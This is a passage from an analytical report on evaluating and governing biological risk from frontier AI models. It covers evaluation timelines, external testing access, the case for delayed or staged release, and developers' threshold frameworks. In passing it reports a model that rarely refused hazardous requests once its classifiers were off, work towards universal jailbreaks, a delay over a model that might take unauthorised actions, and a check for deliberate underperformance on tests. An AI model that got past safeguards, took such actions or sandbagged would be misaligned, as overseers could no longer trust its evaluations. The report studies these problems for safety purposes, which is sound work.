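A trial with human participants takes much longer than any of these intervals. Hong and colleagues' novices worked in the laboratory between June and August 2025, and the study came out in 2026. At least 185 days therefore passed between the start of the work and publication (30 June to 1 January), and recruiting 153 people took additional time. All six Anthropic releases came within 153 days. If researchers had started a trial of Mythos 5 on its release day and taken the same 185 days, they would publish on 11 December. Anthropic has already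 released five sets of models since Mythos 5.

Not all of these releases made older results obsolete. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier, judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, and put Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Without these three, the intervals are 84 and 69 days, still less than half the length of the trial. Anthropic's gains in biology over this period were also modest, so researchers might learn a good deal about Mythos 5.2 from a trial of Mythos 5. But they would need to establish that the two models are similar enough, and models have largely outgrown the quick tests that researchers would use for the comparison.

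Anthropic's overview of risk also goes out of date. The August report covers models and actions as of 15 July, and Opus 5 came out nine days later. To keep the assessment current, Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model that explains whether the model changes the report's conclusions. For some models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip slow methods such as uplift trials, because the results are unlikely to change the decision. This is reasonable for any single model, but several small improvements could add up before anyone runs another trial.

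### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much can change before a launch. SecureBio gained access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

Besides using classifiers, OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request in one hazardous category throughout the assessment. SecureBio also tested a version with the biology classifiers switched off, to see whether the model would refuse on its own. The most important finding was that it refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every time in this test.

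The classifiers hid the weakness from anyone looking only at the finished product. It still mattered, because an attacker might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. About a week after SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a repaired version that refused every request with the classifiers still off, so the original result was out of date.

The schedule left little time to fix a worse problem. SecureBio had seven days between receiving the updated candidates and delivering its final report, and OpenAI then had four days before the launch. A model that refuses one set of requests may still comply with others, and a serious problem in the final report would probably have forced OpenAI to choose between delaying the release and launching with a hurried fix. The public learned of the weakness when SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15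 days after the launch.

Even so, SecureBio had about two and a half times as long as it did for GPT-5.5 in the spring. It tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April and did not run a second round on an updated version.

### The case for deeper outside access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need more time, more information and deeper access to the models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra spanned 15 weekdays from first access to final report.

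With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and also more likely to raise a false alarm, because they have less chance to check a surprising result.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

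- At the most basic level, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the company built and tested it. The company may also provide versions without safety training or with the classifiers off. This might be enough for a minor update.
- The middle level adds some view of the model's internal workings, the ability to train it further on the evaluators' own data, and substantial information about the company's methods. It would suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
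- The deepest level gives full access to the internal workings and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for a step change in ability, or when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

Further training can reveal abilities that ordinary requests do not bring out. An evaluator who finds one this way learns what a determined user might achieve later, so the result should stay valid for longer.

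Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and company staff have to prepare and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator opens, and a dedicated contact person. Longer testing makes an evaluation more thorough, but they acknowledge that the model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' version is no longer close to the one the company launches. Evaluators can reduce this problem by repeating their most important tests on the final version, as SecureBio did with the refusals.

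Independence is another reason for outside access. Epoch AI notes that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result creates extra work and restrictions. It would trust outside organisations more, but found that they tested less often and sometimes did not name the models. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suggest that, at a minimum for biology, an outside assessor should read all the private data behind a company's decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This would take less time than new experiments, but any flaws in the company's own tests would carry over into the assessor's conclusion.

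### Which results last

If a model completes a task once and the testers check the result properly, they know that the model can do the task, and later failures do not change this. A failure can go out of date because it shows only that the model failed with the testers' prompts, tools and budget.

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level and assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who can retry many times might find that rate good enough. The 14% also applies only to the testers' set-up, so a better tool could raise the rate further without any change to the model.

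Findings of danger also carry over to later models better than findings of safety do. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, but treats it as if it has, partly because it is generally more capable than earlier models Anthropic had already put in that category. A company could not similarly conclude that a more capable model is safe because an earlier one was. Even a finding of danger may not carry over, since later models can score lower, as GPT-6.2 Astra did compared with GPT-6 Astra on two of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

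A finding that a model is dangerous holds up only if the test measured the right thing. A high score is weak evidence if the graders accept DNA designs that would not work. Results about safeguards can become too pessimistic when a developer repairs a weak filter, which can take only days, or too optimistic when an attacker finds a way around a strong one. A model's uplift, meaning the help it adds beyond what other tools provide, can also shrink as freely available tools improve, even though its answers remain as dangerous as before.

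### Testing again, and allowing for error

Regular laboratory trials would be one way to keep the evidence up to date. Epoch AI suggests running them at set intervals, perhaps every six months, since a trial for every release would cost too much. They would provide much stronger evidence than another set of questions, but Anthropic's six releases from June to November 2026 could all have fallen between two trials. The results could also mislead, because volunteers working in a well-equipped laboratory on a simple substitute task may do better than a real attacker would, while volunteers with a few weeks and little personal motivation may do worse.

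Developers can instead leave a safety margin, adding safeguards before a model reaches the level that would require them. For example, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still gave the public version the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, citing the model's advanced abilities.

The right margin depends on how wrong the tests might be and how much models will improve before they are tested again. Suppose a developer knows that a score of 60 marks real danger, that its tests may underestimate a model by five points, and that each new model gains three. To cover two more releases without new tests, it should act at 49. In biology, nobody knows what score marks real danger, so developers have to use their judgement to set the margin. A wider margin also blocks more harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its conservative safeguards would sometimes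 catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

A good forecast of the next model would allow a narrower margin. Anthropic already tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend across them when it makes its final decision. Predicting further ahead is harder, as the virology scores show. Extending the trend in OpenAI's scores up to April 2026 would have given a forecast of about 57% for November, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. The same method would have overestimated Claude's progress. Claude's best score rose nine points between February and April, and at that pace it would have reached about 80% by September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Even with a correct forecast of the score, we would not know how much more the model could help someone in a laboratory.

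Evaluators can also retest models that have already been released, which is the only way to catch abilities that come from new tools or better prompts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends continuous reassessment of the risks from agents that use biological software. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need lasting access to the same version of a model, even after the company has replaced it, so that others can repeat their work. Retesting takes staff and computing power away from testing the next model, and it happens after the public has already been using the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a bad result can only serve as a warning.

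## What is the case for slowing or staging a release?

Slowing or staging a release gives a developer time to improve safeguards, lets defenders prepare, and allows problems to be found while few people have access. In biology, a few weeks is long enough for a developer to repair and test its own safeguards, but far too short to produce a vaccine or build better disease surveillance. Whether a delay does more good than harm depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate precisely enough to settle the question. Blocking only a model's biological capabilities sacrifices far fewer benefits than holding back the whole model, so it makes sense over a wider range of estimates.

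### Time to build and check safeguards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most general argument for delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He argued that a model's risk depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, and that good safeguards take time to build, so a developer should wait if a model is ready before its safeguards are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build and test it. He still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

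Anthropic has acted on this argument. On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, but *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the six weeks apply to the start of training for the next model. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no fixed length for the release pause.

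OpenAI used similar reasoning in September when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI was concerned that the model might take unauthorised actions, not that someone might misuse its knowledge of biology.

Extra time also lets testers search more thoroughly for weaknesses. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing, and a longer round might have shown whether the method could work.

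A developer can often improve its safeguards without holding back the whole model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked, then made the block more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A company that waits alone may also lose ground to its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic made this argument in February 2026.

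The broad block is a good alternative to delay only if it reliably catches dangerous requests. Anthropic's pause in November suggests that the company doubts its classifiers are good enough for its next models, in which case delay is safer. But delay only postpones the risk unless the company uses the time to improve something, such as its safeguards.

### A head start for defenders

The argument for giving defenders early access has three premises:

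1. A new model can help defenders as well as attackers.
2. Defenders who get the model first can protect people before attackers are able to use it.
3. Attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere in the meantime.

If all three hold, the developer should release the model to defenders first and to the public later.

In October 2026, Amodei made the case for Anthropic's staged release of its Mythos models. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners who used the models to protect computer systems. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. SecureBio calls the early access an "ad hoc success", ad hoc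 because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study this kind of head start in software. In the game, a company decides when attackers and defenders each get its AI model, and the two sides then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In this race, the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, which early access provides. Giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender, and can make things worse, because the defender has more to do. Withholding it from both sides does not help either.

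The software industry already gives defenders a head start. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Landolt and colleagues also cite Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. Their numerical results are weaker evidence than these examples, because they asked a panel of language models to estimate how much AI helps attackers and defenders.

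Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the premises into a condition that a developer can check. Defenders must finish putting their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute for the model, and also before the developer releases it to the public. Commey treats each side as having a constant chance of finishing at any moment. The probability that the head start works is then

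μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where τ is the length of the head start in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute.

In Commey's baseline case, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute for an unreleased model. If defenders get a six-week head start and need an average of one month to fix a piece of software, the formula gives them a 72% chance of finishing in time. If they instead need an average of two years to build a biological defence, their chance falls to 5%. Even if the developer never released the model publicly, that chance would rise only to 34%, because attackers would probably find a substitute first. The one-month and two-year figures are invented. The 5% is also an optimistic estimate, because the formula allows some projects that average two years to finish within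 the first six weeks.

Real biological defences take at least as long to put in place as this example assumes. COVID-19 vaccine developers set a speed record, and still needed nearly 11 months to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to the first authorisation based on a large trial. They also knew which virus they were fighting, which developers would not know from a warning about a model's skill in virology. Disease surveillance needs laboratories, trained staff and steady funding in many countries. Screening DNA orders protects people only if most suppliers do it, which may require new laws.

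A few weeks could still help with narrower tasks. If testers found a specific gap in a DNA supplier's screening software, the supplier might be able to close it before the model launched. This is the nearest biological equivalent to a software patch. The developer could also brief governments and repair its own classifiers.

The slower defences take years to build, whatever release date a company chooses for one model. A RAND report in August 2026 proposed nine measures that reinforce one another, including controls on sensitive biological data and on the materials for making a weapon. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). If Guerra is right, governments still have some time to build these defences, but delaying a release by six weeks would add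 very little to that time.

In biology, the head-start argument therefore supports giving trusted users long-term access more than it supports a short delay for everyone. Vaccine researchers could use a model's full abilities for years while the public used a restricted version. The priorities Chan and colleagues propose include privileged access to frontier models and using AI to watch for new pathogens.

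Delaying access for everyone can put defenders at a disadvantage. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders without access take 1.43 years to find a substitute, while sophisticated attackers, who may be able to steal a model or use one from abroad, take 1.05 years. On average, the attackers would get the capability first. Restricting access can still stop less capable attackers who depend on public access. Each of the four release policies in the study, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything.

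### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A company that is unsure whether to release a model should lean towards waiting, because it can end a delay at any time but can't undo the harm if someone uses the model to start a pandemic. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it blocked most biology in Fable 5. It expected to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted this because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

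Delay can also cause permanent losses. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, releasing it later can't help the patients who died in the meantime. Commey also allows for permanent losses under restricted access, for example if someone breaches the company's systems, but sets these losses at zero in the baseline case.

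Supporters of delay can reply that a pandemic could kill millions of people, a much larger loss than a six-week delay would cause. Researchers would still have the previous model during the delay, so they would lose only the extra help from the new one. This is a good defence of short delays, but it weakens as the delay grows and the lost research adds up.

The case for waiting also depends on how the company releases the model, since it can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall published weights. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 shortly after launch under pressure from the US government, and later restored access. The case is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weaker for a hosted model whose developer would notice misuse quickly.

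### When testers cannot rule danger out

A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may still have that skill. If wrongly trusting a dangerous model is also much worse than wrongly restricting a safe one, developers should add safeguards before they have proof of danger. OpenAI took this position in 2025, writing that it was not "acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

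Company thresholds can have the opposite effect. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic needs evidence that a model can help with almost the whole process of developing a novel weapon before concluding that it has reached the CB-2 threshold. A single missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it has not, and some step will always be uncertain because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

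The same test results can fail to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. The decision then depends on which of the two the company has to prove. Anthropic was cautious in adding extra safeguards to models it judged to be below CB-2, but it had not committed to doing so in advance.

The post proposes warning levels below the main threshold, based on results that companies can measure, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model and how often a person has to correct its work. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards for any model that halves the time experts need for one difficult stage. The company would then have to act on partial evidence of danger that it can now treat as inconclusive.

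The more a restriction burdens users, the stronger the evidence of danger should be. Uncertainty can justify an extra classifier that inconveniences a few users, but a long delay for everyone needs stronger evidence. If uncertainty alone were enough, it would justify restricting every future model, because no test could ever prove one harmless. Developers could also disregard evidence against a restriction, such as the laboratory trial in which novices with a model did not clearly outperform those without. The developer should also state which results would end the restriction, because a restriction that no result could end is in effect a ban.

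### Small steps and early warnings

A staged release gives the developer a chance to find faults while only a few people can exploit them. This works only if problems show up among the first users and the developer can fix them before letting in more people. Anthropic takes a similar approach to jailbreaks. It thinks it probably cannot prevent all of them, so it tries to make the rest take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

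Developers can also take small steps between models. OpenAI put early versions of its biological safeguards on less capable models such as o3, and used what it learned to improve its automated systems and human reviews. It had therefore practised running the safeguards before it released a more dangerous model.

But a first stage with no detected misuse is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Suppose a company gives 10,000 people access and detects no attempts to misuse the model. The true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among a million users, that would be 300 people. This estimate holds only if the company would have detected every attempt and if later users resemble the first ones, which is unlikely if the first ones are vetted scientists. Biological projects can also take months, so a stage lasting a few weeks may end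 before an attacker has produced anything.

Small steps are more useful for finding faults in safeguards, because a monitor can detect an attempted jailbreak long before anyone enters a laboratory. Developers also have to keep testing after launch, since a model's behaviour can change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. That change was welcome, but a model could also become more willing to answer dangerous prompts, and a developer relying on its launch tests would miss it.

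### A break-even example

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how these arguments combine. A company can release a model now or wait six weeks for better safeguards, and either way it will retire the model a year from now.

- The model's benefits are worth $100 million a week, so a six-week delay costs $600 million.
- A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.
- The better safeguards would remove half of the risk.
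- With the present safeguards, there is a small chance each week that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe.

Releasing the model now would expose the public to 52 weeks of risk. Waiting would cut that to 46 weeks at half the weekly risk, equivalent to 23 weeks at the full rate, so the delay removes 29 weeks' worth of risk. The delay breaks even if the weekly chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 48,000, or roughly 1 in 930 over the year. If the weekly chance is 1 in 10,000, the delay prevents an expected loss of $2.9 billion and is clearly worthwhile, but if it is 1 in a million, the delay prevents an expected loss of only $29 million, too little to justify it.

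We cannot tell from present evidence which of these estimates is closer to the truth. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a weekly chance as high as 5.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the weekly chance was below 1 in 48,000, we would need about 2,800 years without one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded that nobody can validate a model for predicting rare events that have never happened. The panel did estimate a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 within ten years, by assuming that such attacks follow the same pattern as smaller, more frequent ones. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to extrapolate from.

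The result also depends on what would happen without the delay. If the company would add the same safeguards six weeks after launch anyway, waiting removes only six weeks of risk, and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 10,000. The break-even chance may also be higher for the company than for society. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of society's losses from a catastrophe, the chance would have to be ten times as high to justify the same delay. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. A delay uses up some of that time, so each week of it could lose the company more than an average week's revenue.

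Suppose the company instead releases the model now and blocks only biology until the better safeguards are ready in six weeks. Biology accounts for 5% of the benefits, so the block costs $30 million in total. All the catastrophic risk comes from biology, and the block removes 90% of that risk. The table compares both options with releasing everything now.

| Weekly chance of catastrophe | Net gain from delaying the whole model | Net gain from blocking biology |
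|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −$571 million | −$2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | −$310 million | $254 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.30 billion | $2.81 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $28.40 billion | $28.37 billion |

The block is the best of the three choices when the weekly chance is between about 1 in 950,000 and 1 in 1,050, so the company can be very unsure about the risk and still have good reason to choose the block. But if the block stops only half of the risk, delaying the whole model becomes the better choice at about 1 in 5,300, so the company needs to know how well its classifiers work.

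The 5% figure may also be too low. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, and in August, two months after Fable 5's launch, it was still blocking professional biology research and drug development. If biology accounted for half of the model's benefits, the six-week block would cost $300 million. The block would then be better than releasing everything only if the weekly chance of catastrophe exceeded about 1 in 95,000.

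## What do developers' own rules require?

The leading developers' rules call for safeguards when a model becomes good at biology, and a release has to wait only if those safeguards are not ready. OpenAI and Google commit to holding back a model that has crossed a threshold until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic instead promises particular protections, and its explicit commitments to delay concern AI that can automate AI research. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

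### The thresholds

The three main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Each has a lower and a higher threshold for biology.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known types of weapon, and to use them, with potentially catastrophic results |
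| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing novel weapons |
| OpenAI | High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human help |
| Google | Tracked Capability Level | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
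| Google | Critical Capability Level | Help the same people enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

Google and OpenAI both use the name "Critical", but for different thresholds. Google's Critical level concerns people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. A Google model below Critical is therefore not necessarily weaker or safer than an OpenAI model rated High.

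All three companies measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares it against the tools available in 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic defines CB-2 in the most detail. It covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the specialists it would otherwise need number in the hundreds. With the model's help, the team must be able to complete the whole project, from design to use.

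### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, so a lack of safeguards could delay development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

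Google sets an alert threshold below its Critical level, so that a model triggers a closer look before it becomes dangerous. If the model reaches Critical, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and an internal governance body has to accept it before release. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that without appropriate safeguards "we would not be launching". But Google requires these safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company. It can keep using and developing the model internally, and it may let a small number of trusted testers use the model before completing the full assessment.

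If Google decides after an alert that the model is still far from the Critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. This makes sense if Google set the original threshold too low, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a correction from a change made for convenience.

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model at CB-1, it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections: classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong as these to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

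Anthropic recommends a much stricter industry standard for CB-2. Under it, developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. This would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Since February 2026, Anthropic's position has been that it cannot commit to meeting its industry recommendations on its own.

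Anthropic has committed to delaying development and release in some circumstances, which depend partly on its competitors. These commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering them. Whether to pause over biological capabilities is therefore up to Anthropic's leaders. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its pause on new frontier releases in November shows that it sometimes will.

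Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve each Risk Report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

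Meta set blunter rules in the framework it published in February 2025. Under that framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model that uniquely made such a catastrophe possible. The word "uniquely" makes the second rule hard to trigger, since a model might be very dangerous without being the only way to cause the harm.

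xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on the finished product: its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is easier to check than a threshold based on uplift, but it is not very strict. If a model answers 5% of such requests and each result is independent, someone who makes 20 different requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The company now also reports on what its models can do: xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

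### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic explained in unusual detail why it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its staff and outside specialists tested several versions of the model, and the work with human experts mostly used a version without safety training. Anthropic's subject experts wrote up the findings, colleagues commented on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

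The decision on CB-1 was fairly easy because Anthropic had been unable to rule out the threshold for weaker models. It therefore assumed, as it later did for Mythos 5.1, that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. The test scores only partly supported this assumption. Mythos 5 comfortably passed Anthropic's notable level on the virology test and one of the two long planning tasks, but fell just short on the other.

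Anthropic had to weigh conflicting evidence on CB-2. The strongest sign that the model had reached the threshold came from an earlier run of the crop disease exercise. Three of the six teams in that run had a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

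Generalist teams took the top two places, and Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least on some tasks. But with only six teams, luck could easily explain the order. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher. Neither result suggests that specialists have a large advantage when everyone has the model.

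Mythos 5 also did well at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. When testers supplied a set of potentially misleading training data, the predictions of several earlier models got worse, but those of Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic saw this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several outside experts said the model had given them work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

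However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that experts considered new, and its designs tended to be too complicated. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. It gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real projects, and because getting the best results from the model took expertise in both science and AI.

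Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success. But CB-2 requires a model to replace the rare specialist, not just help people who already have expertise.

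This gap explains why Anthropic added safeguards that its verdict did not require. It believed that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", so it put new classifiers on Fable 5 to block advanced biology research and planned to give vetted users access to Mythos 5 for beneficial work. These measures closely resemble the wider protections that Anthropic plans for CB-2, so ordinary users would probably have noticed little difference if it had reached the opposite verdict.

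The verdict mattered more for security. If Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it was meeting its recommended industry standard, including protection against well-resourced thieves. Anthropic kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined and highly capable state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but did not think such states were prioritising an attempt. It judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

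In September Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and in November it decided the same about Mythos 5.2.

### Where OpenAI and Google place their models

Fortune reported in June 2025, well before the current generation of models, that OpenAI executives expected their models to reach High in biology. The company now rates its GPT-6 models High. To reach Critical, a model would have to help experts create something new or do the whole job itself, and a virology quiz cannot test either ability. OpenAI's newer tests come closer, such as one in the GPT-6.2 system card that has models predict the results of unpublished experiments. But predicting results is only one part of research, so a high score would not be enough to show that a model had reached Critical.

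OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows how it might act on uncertain evidence. After testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in that field, within a day of reaching that conclusion. If it applied the same standard to biology, it could act before it had proof that a model could help create a new threat. Anthropic also could not rule out that Mythos 5 replaced world-class experts in a few areas, but its CB-2 threshold covers a whole project, so doubt about those areas did not determine whether the model met it.

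According to The Decoder, Google found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the company's lower threshold, the alert threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. King told Axios in July 2026 that no model had yet reached a Critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the newer model separately against the Critical and Tracked levels. The assessment includes outside testing, and Google also considered whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

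### Are the rules too vague?

The hardest decisions depend on words the companies have not defined precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, approves of the general approach to preventing misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google's rules have the same weakness, since a release depends on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which he says decides on thresholds by gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He adds that most of these decisions turn out well.

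Some critics think vagueness matters more in other rules than in the biology rules. According to the commentary on OpenAI's rules, biological misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because small incidents will probably come to light before large ones. That is a reasonable expectation for many kinds of misuse, but the first serious incident with a contagious pathogen could be the largest.

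Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or exactly which safeguards will be enough. Its first policy required a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the danger level, but it dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it. Google likewise accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

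The companies have a point, because models quickly outgrow fixed tests. But a company could still make a firm commitment by publishing, before it tests each new model, the results that would change its decision. It could choose different ones for the next model. Anthropic already does something like this when it sets notable scores for individual tests, but a model can pass several of them without changing the verdict on CB-2.

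### Companies judge themselves

Developers choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release, and outsiders can check these decisions using only what the companies publish. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examined system cards and safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a test result to a safety claim, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement that they can only partly trace to the evidence.

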